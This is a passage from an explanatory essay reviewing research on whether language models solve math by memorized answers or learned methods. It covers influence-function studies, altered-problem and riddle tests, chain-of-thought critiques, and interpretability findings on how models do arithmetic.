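Cook and colleagues also compared learning from code with learning from examples. They used new variants of old ciphers, which shift each letter a certain number of places along the alphabet. Examples on the web mostly use a few popular shifts, such as 13, so the team made their training examples similarly lopsided. GPT-4o trained on these examples did worse on the less common shifts. When it was trained on the cipher's code instead, its accuracy depended much less on the shift. Both versions could decode a message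 using a method learned from training data, but only the one trained on code had learned something close to the general rule.

### Influence on how a model works

A model can also pick up methods when it is fine-tuned on worked solutions from a stronger model. In *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025) traced this stage with Infra, their method based on influence functions. They used it to estimate how much each training example raised the model's confidence in a set of 100 correct answers. Math and code examples each helped with the other subject. Hard math problems helped with both, while easy coding tasks were best for coding.

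They tested this by replacing easy math problems with harder ones and hard coding tasks with easier ones, then retraining a model with 7 billion weights on the same number of examples. Its score on the 2024 AIME competition doubled from 10% to 20%, and its score on a coding test rose from 33.8% to 35.3%. The AIME gain was only three more problems solved, six out of 30 instead of three. The opposite replacement should have lowered the scores, but it raised the AIME score to 13%. It did lower the coding score to 30%, which is better evidence that the influence scores captured a real effect.

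Another experiment by Kou and colleagues bears more directly on the difference between answers and procedures. Many of the worked solutions keep looking for another approach after reaching the correct answer. When the researchers cut these passages and retrained the model, its score on a test of 500 math problems fell from 77.2% to 73.8%. Since the passages came after the answers, the model probably lost some practice in working on problems rather than stored answers. The most influential tokens in the math solutions included "Wait", "However" and "Therefore", which have no mathematical content of their own.

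This fits a broader kind of learning than Ruis and colleagues found. In their study, documents that influenced one type of math problem generally did not similarly influence another. The studies covered different stages of training and measured different things, so they don't contradict each other. But a habit like trying a second approach can help with almost any problem, which makes it more widely useful than the slope formula.

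### Tracing a circuit instead of an answer

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) asked which training data produced induction heads, small components of a model that continue repeated patterns. If a text contains "Mrs Dalloway" and later "Mrs" again, an induction head makes "Dalloway" more likely to come next. It does the same for a newly invented name, so it carries out a simple procedure and doesn't store names.

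They changed the influence calculation to measure how well the head continues patterns, instead of the probability of an answer, and to include only the head's own weights. Then they tested the results by changing the training data of four small models, with 14 million to 160 million weights, while the heads were forming. Removing the highest-scoring samples, at most 10% of the total, slowed or weakened the heads' development, and repeating those samples sped it up. Removing or repeating random samples had no such effect.

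The influential samples were full of repetition. They included LaTeX and XML markup, database entries, and meaningless strings like "AczgAczgAczg". Chen and colleagues had a language model describe the patterns in such samples and write programs to generate new text with the same patterns. Adding this artificial text improved the heads' scores by about 10% to 16% in the four models, so the repetition seems to matter more than what the text is about.

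The heads eventually reached about the same level even without the high-scoring samples. They also kept improving when the team ignored a random 95% of the samples in part of the training. Chen and colleagues concluded that the heads come from the training data as a whole, and that the influential samples mainly affect how fast the heads form. The models are tiny and the procedure is very simple, but the experiment has an advantage over most influence studies because the team changed the data and observed the mechanism change.

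The induction head also exposes an assumption in the phrase "similar tricks in the training data". We can trace it to training data, but there may be no document that describes the trick. An XML file, for example, repeats itself without explaining how to continue a pattern, and a model that can continue patterns predicts the file better.

### When a model learns from its own attempts

Tools for tracing what a model learned from its own attempts during reinforcement learning are at an early stage. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) called it an open question how to use influence functions to choose problems for reinforcement learning with checkable answers. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) describes scoring a model's attempts by influence to filter out those that may have reached the right answer through bad reasoning. Both papers aim to improve training,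 and neither offers a way to trace a finished solution back to a textbook.

Researchers can avoid this problem by training small models from scratch on data they fully control. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, did this with artificial word problems. They pretrained their model on problems that need 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then used reinforcement learning on problems of various lengths. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

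On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning made the model more likely to succeed at the first attempt, but didn't increase the share of problems it solved at least once in 128 attempts. The model just became more reliable on problems it could already solve. After training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, however, it also solved more problems with 15 to 20, which were longer than any it had seen at either stage of training.

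The basics still had to come from pretraining. In another experiment, the team used problems with the same structure in a different setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. When simple examples from the new setting made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, reinforcement learning failed to transfer the model's skills to that setting. When they made up 1%, the skills transferred even to problems with 20 operations.

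In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in chess. They pretrained models on games between people and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, the reinforcement learning mostly raised the probability of correct moves the model already tended to choose. On hard puzzles, it could also make correct moves likely that the model had almost never chosen, though it made some wrong moves more likely too.

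Reinforcement learning, then, seems to let a model combine steps it learned from text into longer solutions. But the models in these experiments had at most a billion weights, and chess moves and artificial word problems are much tidier than research mathematics. It's a reasonable guess that the same happens in the models that now solve open problems, but nobody has traced it in those models.

### What "traceable to a similar trick" amounts to

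Suppose we deleted from the training data every page stating that the line through (93, 28) and (74, 47) has slope −1. A model that had stored this answer would lose it, but a model that had learned the slope formula could still calculate it. If we also deleted every page that gives or uses the formula, the second model would probably fail too. Both models depend on their training data, but the first depends on a page about this problem and the second on pages about problems of this kind. Without a page that solves this problem, the second model also has to recognize that the formula applies, put the four numbers in the right places and carry out the calculation.

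Tao's phrase "similar tricks" describes the second model well. For slopes, there is fairly good evidence that real models resemble it, since their most influential documents contained the formula and the same documents were influential for different points. For two-step arithmetic, there is good evidence that models don't retrieve stored answers, but less evidence about which procedure they use instead. For equations, the influence scores are inconclusive.

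The phrase fits less well in the other cases. The heads that Chen and colleagues studied came from repetitive text in which nobody had written down a trick, and the longer solutions in Zhang, Neubig and Yue's experiment combined familiar steps at a length that no training example had. One can call all of these solutions traceable, but should specify whether the training data contained the answer, the method, only the separate steps, or just a pattern that made the method worth learning.

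## How far a learned method reaches

Stored answers and learned methods give different results when a problem changes, so researchers can look for the difference by altering a problem that the model solves and seeing whether it still solves it. They do not need access to the training data or the model's internal activity.

### Altering a problem

Altering a problem can change its wording but not its answer, or change its answer while leaving nearly all the wording the same. Consider the problem "Ana buys 6 tickets at $8 each and pays with a $50 bill. How much change does she get?", whose answer is $2. Suppose one solver has memorized this text and its answer, and another has only a template that multiplies the first two numbers and subtracts the result from the third.

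| Version of the problem | Right answer | Memorized answer | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $2 | $2 | $2 |
| 5 tickets instead of 6 | $10 | $2 | $10 |
| "Six tickets cost $8 apiece. What is left of Ana's $50 if she buys them?" | $2 | nothing stored | $2 |
| "at $8 each" becomes "at $8 for all of them" | $42 | $2 | $2 |

A solver that works out what the words mean gets all four right. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains the logic of the two middle rows. A model that relies on memory should repeat the old answer when a number changes, and may fail when only the words change. A model that reasons should change its answer in the first case and keep it in the second.

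The template passes both of these tests, though, and fails only when someone changes what the numbers represent. So a memorized answer is fairly easy to rule out, but to rule out a template, researchers have to guess which one the model might be using and write a problem on which it gives the wrong answer.

### Early tests: base 9 and spare kiwis

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) altered the rules of 11 familiar tasks. In one, models added two-digit numbers in base 9 instead of base 10. In base 9, you carry at nine, so 27 + 15 is 43 rather than 42, because 7 + 5 makes one nine with three left over. The procedure is otherwise the same as in ordinary addition.

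GPT-4, the strongest of the four models tested, wrote out its steps and got 98.2% of the sums right in base 10 but only 38.6% in base 9. It had mostly understood the instruction, since it could give the next number in base 9 in 90% of cases. It did better in base 8 (60.2%) and base 16 (74.0%), which are more common in text than bases 9 and 11. This suggests GPT-4's success depended partly on how often it had seen a base in training.

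But when Wu and colleagues put 16 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's score in base 9 rose to 88.4%. There are more than 5,000 possible sums, so GPT-4 can't have copied its answers from the examples. It must have had a more general method that it didn't use reliably without them. Wu and colleagues therefore hold that one model can both reason and recite.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular test of grade-school math word problems, and made 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. They tested 25 models, and most did worse on the new versions than on the originals, which may have leaked into their training data. Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google, fell from 87.0% to 79.1%, while GPT-4o barely changed, from 95.0% to 94.9%. The drops are weaker evidence than the publicity suggested, because Mirzadeh and colleagues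 concede that they are not statistically significant under a different test that some critics prefer.

Their other experiment is more convincing. They added a fact to each problem that sounds relevant but isn't. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and 88 on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit small. The total is 190, but o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. With such additions, GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, and the score of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, fell from 80.7% to 18.0%. Textbook word problems rarely contain useless numbers, so the template "do something with every number" nearly always works, and many of the models seem to have been using it.

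Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models probably can't reason logically and instead imitate steps from their training data. They contrasted the models with a pupil who understands mathematics, but they didn't test any pupils. Some pupils would presumably also subtract the small kiwis from the total, as the models did.

### How later models have done

There were already signs of improvement in 2024. Mirzadeh and colleagues made the problems harder by adding two relevant conditions. Gemma 2 9B's score fell to 41.8%, while o1-preview, the best model in the study, scored 94.0%, slightly more than on the ordinary versions. It was also the least affected by irrelevant facts, though its score still fell from 92.7% to 77.4%.

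Liu and colleagues tested Qwen models trained on solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They picked grade-school problems that a model could solve without writing any steps, because it was most likely to have memorized those. Then they changed one number in each problem. The largest model, with 32 billion weights, still gave the old answer to 32% of the problems when it had to answer in English without steps, and to 20% when it could write out steps.

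Both figures overstate the role of memory. About a tenth of the edits left the correct answer unchanged, and the old answer counted even if it appeared in only one of ten attempts. When the problems were reworded, the same model solved 81% of them without writing out steps and 99% with steps. It had probably memorized some answers, but it calculated most of them, and it calculated more of them when it wrote out its work.

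These models are all far less capable than those that solved open research problems in 2026, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. They do show that a single model can recall some answers and calculate others in the same problem set.

### Riddles without the trick

Riddles test for templates better than sums do, because most riddles call for the same approach, which is to look for the trick. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, June 2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each by changing a few words. In one riddle, six people each take an egg from a basket of six, yet one egg is still in the basket. The usual solution is that the last person took the basket with the egg in it. In the altered version, only five people take an egg, so the remaining egg needs no explanation.

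The researchers put all 60 questions to nine models, ten times each, and asked for one answer and a one-sentence explanation. Another language model scored the answers, and its scores agreed well with those of a person who scored 240 of them. The scoring also allowed for unexpected answers that solved the problem logically.

On average, the models got 84.9% of the real riddles right and 50.7% of the look-alikes. The first column of figures below comes from a separate memorization check, in which each model received the first 40% of a real riddle's words and was asked to continue word for word.

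| Model | Riddles completed almost word for word | Real riddles right | Look-alikes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
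| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the models on real riddles and lowest on questions that only resembled riddles. In 90.8% of their wrong answers to these look-alikes, the models had looked for a trick that wasn't there.

Memory seems to have played a part in this. Models that could recite more riddles also solved more of them. The better a model remembered a particular riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the look-alike. We would expect this pattern if the models sometimes retrieved the original riddle's answer.

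However, Gemini 3.1 Pro could recite as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and still got 86.0% of the look-alikes right. Memorizing a riddle evidently doesn't force a model to misread a similar question, though some models make this mistake much more often than others.

Fascendini and colleagues also tested 100 adults at Princeton University, who each answered three riddles and three look-alikes on paper with no time limit. People showed the opposite pattern, getting 50.5% of the riddles and 80.5% of the look-alikes right. They looked for a trick in 63.3% of the real riddles but only 11.6% of the look-alikes, compared with 82.7% and 49.7% for the models. Fascendini and colleagues take this as evidence that people choose their approach by what a question requires, while models choose by what it looks like.

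That conclusion is too strong for models in general, partly because of Gemini 3.1 Pro and partly because none of the nine models ran in the mode where it works through a problem before answering. In tests by Liu and colleagues, writing out steps made models noticeably less likely to repeat an old answer, and it could easily do the same here.

The comparison with people isn't quite fair either. The researchers excluded the few answers from participants who already knew the riddle. So the study compares models that have memorized many of the riddles with people who mostly haven't, and it doesn't show how often someone who has heard the egg riddle many times would give the old answer to the new question. It may also be sensible to expect a trick in a question that looks like a riddle. Fascendini and colleagues reply that this doesn't matter, because a model that assumes a trick is likely still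 hasn't checked whether this particular question has one. That's fair, but it means the model failed to attend to the question, not that it couldn't work out that six minus five is one.

### Is chain of thought a mirage?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that a model's written reasoning works on problems that resemble its training data but fails on problems that differ even moderately from it, because the model reproduces patterns and doesn't infer anything.

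The researchers trained small models from scratch on letter-string puzzles so that they could fully control the training data. The puzzles used two basic operations. One shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA. Each puzzle required two operations in a row, and the model wrote the intermediate string before the answer.

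The models scored 100% on combinations of operations they had practised. One test used two operations, a letter shift and moving the first letter to the end. The models had practised three of the four combinations, all except making the move twice. They scored 0.01% on that one, although they had seen both operations many times. The intermediate string was right every time, and only the final answer was wrong. In the training data, a letter shift had always followed an initial move, and the models apparently applied one here too.

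The models also failed when the strings were one letter longer or shorter than in training. But a little extra training fixed the failures on new combinations, even when only about 1.5 in every 10,000 examples showed the new combination.

Zhao and colleagues support their view with a theorem, which in simplified form is:

test error ≤ training error + 2*B*Δ + a term that shrinks as the training data grows

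*B* is the largest error possible on any one problem. Δ measures how different the test problems are from the training problems, from 0 (the same mix) to 1 (no overlap). The theorem is correct but doesn't support the claim. It sets an upper limit on the error, so it can show that a model will succeed when Δ is small, but not that it will fail when Δ is large. For a combination that never occurred in training, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2*B*. That is twice the largest possible error, so the limit rules nothing out, and the evidence that models fail there has to come from the experiments.

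The blogger Sean Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, replied to the first version of the paper, which used a model with about 600,000 weights. He thought this was far too small to support conclusions about real reasoning models. He also argued that applying a fixed list of operations is computation, not reasoning, because it never involves a choice between approaches or a reason to turn back. Real reasoning models often write "wait" and try something else, which a model trained on these puzzles cannot learn to do. He also objected that the paper compares models with an ideal reasoner that doesn't exist, since people also rely on templates and do badly outside their own field.

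The enlarged version of the paper answers the objection about size fairly well. Zhao and colleagues trained models with up to 3 billion weights from scratch, fine-tuned existing models with 8 and 14 billion, and found similar trends. The other two objections stand. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that the puzzles may not capture the complexity of natural language, and that nobody outside the company that built a commercial model can measure how far a question is from its training data.

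There's another reason not to generalize from the missing combination. Training on only three combinations does little to favor learning two separate operations, because three fixed recipes work just as well. Real training data contains far more combinations, too many for a model to learn a recipe for each.

### When training data teaches steps

In October 2026, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) proposed a theory of when a model benefits from learning steps. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* argues that this depends on how far back the model has to look to find the next token. Someone who has just written 2*x* = 20 can continue without knowing how they got there. If solutions in the training data are like this, a model can learn each step separately. If the next token depends on many details scattered across a long text, the model has to match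 the whole text to patterns it has seen, which Nadgir and colleagues call pattern recognition.

Suppose the next token depends only on the last *c* tokens. We can draw a point for every possible run of *c* tokens, and an arrow from one run to another if adding a token and dropping the oldest turns the first into the second. This is a de Bruijn graph, and a written solution is a path along its arrows. The training data needs to include every arrow, but not every path.

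This greatly reduces the training needed. A simpler network might have 10 stages of 3 points each, with an arrow from every point to all 3 points at the next stage. It would have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 paths but only 9 × 9 = 81 arrows, and nine well-chosen paths would include every arrow. Nadgir and colleagues proved that if the paths are chosen at random, a model needs on average at most (number of arrows)/ε examples to have seen every arrow in all but a fraction ε of the paths. For ε = 5%, that is 81/0.05 = 1,620 examples. This is enough because the arrows still unseen by then tend to be ones that few paths use.

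They also proved that, in certain large graphs of this kind, short paths include every arrow that the long ones need. A model could therefore learn from short solutions and then produce much longer ones. This fits Zhang, Neubig and Yue's finding that models solved longer word problems than any they had trained on.

In experiments with artificial data, the number of examples that models needed did grow in proportion to the number of arrows. Some models learned most of the paths in a graph after seeing as few as one in 100 billion of them. But the steps had to be visible in the text for models to learn this efficiently. When the researchers disguised the tokens with a code that changed from one part of the solution to the next, the models didn't learn the simple underlying structure and needed many more examples.

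The theory also probably explains the failure that Zhao and colleagues found. Their training data never contained two moves of the first letter in a row, so an arrow was missing.

To test the theory on a language model, Nadgir and colleagues taught a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights to solve equations such as −4(2*x* + 13) + 10 = −122. One version learned from solutions that state the new equation after each operation:

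- subtract 10 from both sides, which gives −4(2*x* + 13) = −132
- divide both sides by −4, which gives 2*x* + 13 = 33
- subtract 13 from both sides, which gives 2*x* = 20
- divide both sides by 2, which gives *x* = 10

Another version, trained on solutions that list only the operations, got 58.7% of answers right, hardly better than a version that answered with no steps (56.4%). The version that wrote out the equations got 97.3%, but it did clearly worse on problems with more than 12 operations, the most in its training data. In practice, it handled longer problems less well than one might hope from the theorems.

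Random changes to the steps also caused more errors in models that wrote out every equation. The researchers sometimes replaced the model's next operation with a random one, such as adding 5 to both sides. The model could still reach the right answer by working from the new equation, but each extra operation was another chance to make a mistake, which it then carried forward. At the highest replacement rate, the version that wrote equations got 190 answers right, compared with 428 for the version that listed only operations. The operations-only version often ignored its own steps, and up to 35% of its right answers came after incorrect reasoning, compared with at most 3% for the version that wrote equations.

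Here the model whose answers followed from its steps was more fragile because it depended on those steps. A wrong answer after a disturbance therefore doesn't prove that a model was matching patterns. This complicates the usual reading of altered-problem tests, which treats fragility as a sign that a model isn't reasoning, although those tests change the question rather than the work in progress.

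Larger models can also work from just the question and recent text. Nadgir and colleagues let a Qwen model with 14 billion weights use only the question and the last 70 tokens it had written. It kept 75% of its usual accuracy on GSM8K, even though its correct solutions were normally around 1,000 tokens long. When it was given 70 randomly chosen earlier tokens instead, it got nothing right. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, it needed the last 900 tokens to keep 75%. So these models can do much of their reasoning in local steps, but the experiment doesn't show that they learned to reason this way for the reason the theory gives.

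### What failures and successes show

People often apply a familiar method where it doesn't fit. Fascendini and colleagues cite research finding that children tend to overuse a new strategy before they learn when it works. The adults in their own study missed half of the riddles, often because they read them too literally. Nobody would conclude that these adults can't reason, so drawing that conclusion about a model after one such failure would be another case of the double standard that Klowden and Tao criticized.

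A failure shows only that what the model did that time doesn't work on that problem. The specific wrong answer is often more informative. If a model still answers $2 when Ana buys 5 tickets, it probably recalled the old answer. An answer of $9 probably means it used the right method but made a slip. Two models can have the same score but make quite different mistakes, so it was useful that Fascendini and colleagues classified the errors as well as counting them.

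How much help a model needs to recover also matters. GPT-4 needed only 16 examples to do well in base 9, so its low score came mostly from not using a method it already had. Wu and colleagues suspect that people would also do worse in base 9 if they had to hurry, but could get it right given time. They add that base 9 may be slightly harder in itself, because the sums have more digits on average. The letter-puzzle models also recovered quickly, but their recovery is more ambiguous, because they may have learned either the one step they were missing or just one more recipe.

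Success is also hard to interpret, because a problem that looks altered to the researchers may resemble ones in the model's training data. Wu and colleagues point out that nobody can be sure how rare their unusual conditions are there. Their test problems, like those of Mirzadeh and colleagues, are public, so a newer model may have trained on them, and a high score today would mean less than it would have when the tests were new. Gemini 3.1 Pro's good scores on the look-alike riddles could be due to careful reading, or to Google having trained it on trick questions with the trick removed.

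One solution is to control the training data, as Zhao and colleagues and Nadgir and colleagues did, but this is only practical for models much weaker than the best ones. Another is to use problems whose answers can't all be in any training data. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose two ten-digit numbers to add. Nadgir and colleagues put the size of pretraining datasets at around 10¹³ tokens, so there are about eight million sums for every token. A model that reliably gets random sums of this size right can't be looking them up, whatever its developer trained it on. But its score wouldn't show whether it carried digits the way children do or used a quite different method.

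## What arithmetic looks like inside a model

Researchers have made more progress in working out how models do arithmetic than how they do other tasks, partly because they can run a model on every sum of a given size and already know the right answers.

### From stored answers to rotations

The clearest result comes from a tiny network that could only do addition modulo 113, where counting starts again at 0 after 112, so 60 + 70 is 17. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 such sums. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained the network on 30% of them, about 3,830, and tested it on the others. Each number was a separate token, so nothing in the input indicated that 61 comes after 60.

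The network quickly got all of its training sums right but did badly on sums it had never seen. The researchers kept training it on the same sums, and after about 10,000 passes through them, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump "grokking".

By studying the weights, Nanda and colleagues found that the network places each number at an angle on a circle and adds the angles. The step from one number to the next is *k*/113 of a full turn, where *k* is a whole number, so 113 steps always lead back to the starting point. The network uses five such circles at once, with *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

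On the circle with *k* = 14, the number 60 is at 60 × 14/113 = 840/113 of a turn, which is seven full turns plus 49/113, or 156.1°. The number 70 is at 242.1°. The two angles add up to 398.2°, which is a full turn plus 38.2°, the angle of 17.

The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, and adds angles with a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

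Here the formula gives (−0.91)(−0.47) − (0.41)(−0.88) ≈ 0.79, which is the cosine of 38.2°. A similar formula gives the sine. The network then scores each of the 113 possible answers by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the total. The score is 1 if they coincide and −1 if they are directly opposite each other on the circle.

One circle isn't enough, because 25 is only 3.2° away from 17 on this one and scores almost 1 as well. The network therefore adds up the scores from all five circles. If every circle counts equally, which is roughly true, three of the possible answers get these scores:

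| Possible answer | *k* = 14 | *k* = 35 | *k* = 41 | *k* = 42 | *k* = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

Only the right answer lines up on every circle.

Nanda and colleagues found support for this explanation by intervening on the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies made its predictions clearly worse, while removing everything except those five improved them, reducing the loss by 70%.

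They also used the five frequencies to track how the method developed. Removing these frequencies should hurt the performance of a network that relies on rotations, even on its training sums, but hardly affect one that has only stored the answers. The network showed no sign of rotations for the first 1,400 passes. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, removing the frequencies hurt performance more and more, although accuracy on new sums stayed low. The stored answers then faded, and accuracy on new sums jumped. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) similarly divides the network into memorizing and generalizing circuits, and hypothesizes that no others matter much for this task.

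The change depended on weight decay, a common part of training that steadily shrinks the weights. Computing answers with rotations takes smaller weights than storing thousands of answers, so weight decay favors rotations. Without weight decay or something similar, the network only memorized.

So the network was building a general method for thousands of passes while still failing on new problems, and a test that altered its training problems would have missed this. The training data contained only sums, with no trigonometry and no explanation of how to add, so the network can't have copied the method. Tao's either-or doesn't fit this case, because people can follow the method and the training data contained nothing similar. But the network is a toy, and Tao wrote only that AI's methods "may" be one or the other.

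*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts earlier findings that networks trained with different settings can learn quite different mechanisms for the same sums.

Whether a mechanism looks interpretable can also depend on the researchers' tools. Networks that had learned to multiply modulo a prime number seemed to use a clutter of frequencies, so their method looked much harder to understand than the one for addition. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), the clutter appeared because researchers had used a tool designed for addition. With a tool suited to multiplication, the pattern became simple. The network turns multiplication into addition, much as a slide rule does. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 2 is the second power and 6 is the third, their product is the fifth power, which is 5.

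### A bag of heuristics

Language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, and their methods are harder to identify. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four of them: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, and two Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion weights. The problems, such as 226 − 68, covered the four basic operations and used only numbers that form a single token, so the models had to produce the whole answer at once, without writing any steps.

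To find the parts that mattered, the researchers recorded a model's activity on a different problem, such as 21 + 17, then pasted one part's activity into the model's run on 226 − 68 and checked whether the answer changed. In Llama 3 8B, a few parts copy the numbers and the operation to the last position in the text, where the middle and late layers work out the answer. When the researchers replaced everything outside this circuit with average activity, the model kept 96% of its performance, measured by how highly it scored the right answer. In each of the later layers, about 200 neurons (single units whose activity is one number) were enough, or 1.5% of the layer's total.

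Most of these neurons follow a simple rule. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond to an even first number, to two equal numbers, or to a result that leaves a certain remainder when divided by a particular number. No single neuron determines the answer. Suppose that, for 226 − 68, one neuron raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, another those from 140 to 160, and a third those ending in 8. Only 158, the right answer, has its score raised by all three. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", or rules of thumb.

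The researchers defined several types of rule and used a program to check which neurons fitted them. It matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on problems to which the rule applied fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and less on other problems. The models still got many answers right because other rules also supported the correct answers. Switching off 25 neurons in each layer, chosen for their relevance to a particular problem, was enough to bring Pythia-6.9B's accuracy close to zero.

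Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models do arithmetic by combining many memorized rules, rather than by recalling memorized answers or using a robust algorithm. They also looked for a switch like the one in grokking, using copies of Pythia-6.9B saved during training. They found the same kind of mechanism throughout, and it developed gradually. But the earliest copy they examined came from step 23,000 of 143,000, when the model was already fairly good at arithmetic, so they would have missed an earlier switch.

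This is strong evidence that the neurons matter, but weaker evidence that nothing more systematic connects them, because the researchers, as they acknowledge, chose the types of rule themselves. A program that searches for rules of thumb will find one even if the neuron is part of a larger scheme.

The same rules can apply across different ways of writing a problem. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as plain sums, word problems and Python code. A small core of neurons was important in all three formats and followed the same types of rule in each. When a model solved a calculation in one format but not in another, the researchers copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. For addition and subtraction, this corrected more than 97% of the mistakes.

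Naganna and colleagues concluded that a model fails in one format because it doesn't put the shared neurons into the right state, not because it uses a different circuit. The evidence that the formats share neurons is convincing. The repair is less surprising than it sounds, because these neurons are in the later layers, where the answer is already forming, and the researchers may have just copied the answer across.

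### Trigonometry in language models

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama 3.1 8B, but came to a different conclusion. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, they argue that language models add numbers by rotation, much as the tiny network does.

They ran the models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2%, and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. Inside the models, each number seemed to have a position on a line and on several circles, a shape they call a generalized helix. They described the position of a number *a* with nine values. One is *a* itself, and the others are

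cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*), for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A circle with period *T* repeats every *T* numbers. The period-2 circle separates odd from even numbers, and the period-10 circle separates numbers by their last digit. To add 36 and 59 on the period-10 circle, we go 6/10 of a turn and then 9/10, which puts us half a turn from the start, where all the numbers ending in 5 are. On the period-100 circle, we go 36/100 of a turn and then 59/100, and end up at 95.

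In principle, the circle with period 100 is enough on its own for sums below 100, though 95 and 195 fall at the same point on it. But neighboring numbers are only 3.6° apart on this circle, compared with 36° on the circle with period 10, where a little noise does much less harm. Kantamneni and Tegmark likewise suspect that models use circles because adding along a line alone would be too inaccurate.

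One test of whether the models use the helix was to replace the internal activity for a number with its nine-value description. In GPT-J, the replacement raised the score of the right answer 86% as much as the real activity did. For multiplication by 1.5, the figure was only 66%, and a general-purpose statistical summary of the activity did better than the helix. The helix therefore captures most of what the model uses for addition, but it doesn't fully describe how the model represents numbers.

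Kantamneni and Tegmark then followed the addition through GPT-J's 28 layers. Parts of the model, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers to the end of the text. Layers 14 to 18 build the helix for their sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. The researchers suspect that layers 14 to 18 use the trigonometric formulas, but they couldn't isolate that step, which leaves an important gap in the explanation. They also say the models may combine rotation with other methods, because the helix for the sum mattered less in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other models.

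The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to every result ending in 5 follows one of Nikankin's rules, and its activity also repeats with period 10. A model could store numbers as a helix, while the rules describe how its neurons use them. It is still unclear whether the model uses one formula for all sums or a large collection of special cases. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step needed to settle this.

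Other studies haven't settled it either. *Close enough?* (2026), which examines errors in multiplication, reviews evidence that models use slow waves for the approximate size of an answer and fast ones for remainders. It also cites work in which models seemed to have separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even when a three-digit number was a single token.

The mechanism may depend on how developers split numbers into tokens. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) describes models that learned addition from scratch. If an answer is too long for one token, the model has to produce it in blocks of three digits. Each block is a sum modulo 1,000, which encourages the model to represent numbers on circles. If the answer fits into one token, several strategies work, and which one the model learns depends on the training algorithm. Tokenization is therefore part of the mechanism's origin, although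 it isn't described in any training document.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, computes individual sums. They published the results in 2025 in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability papers. The team broke the model's activity down into features and mapped how the features influence one another and the answer. Such maps cover only part of what happens in the model.

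Haiku works on 36 + 59 along two paths at the same time. One path estimates the size of the answer, using a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the last digit, using a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together these results give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

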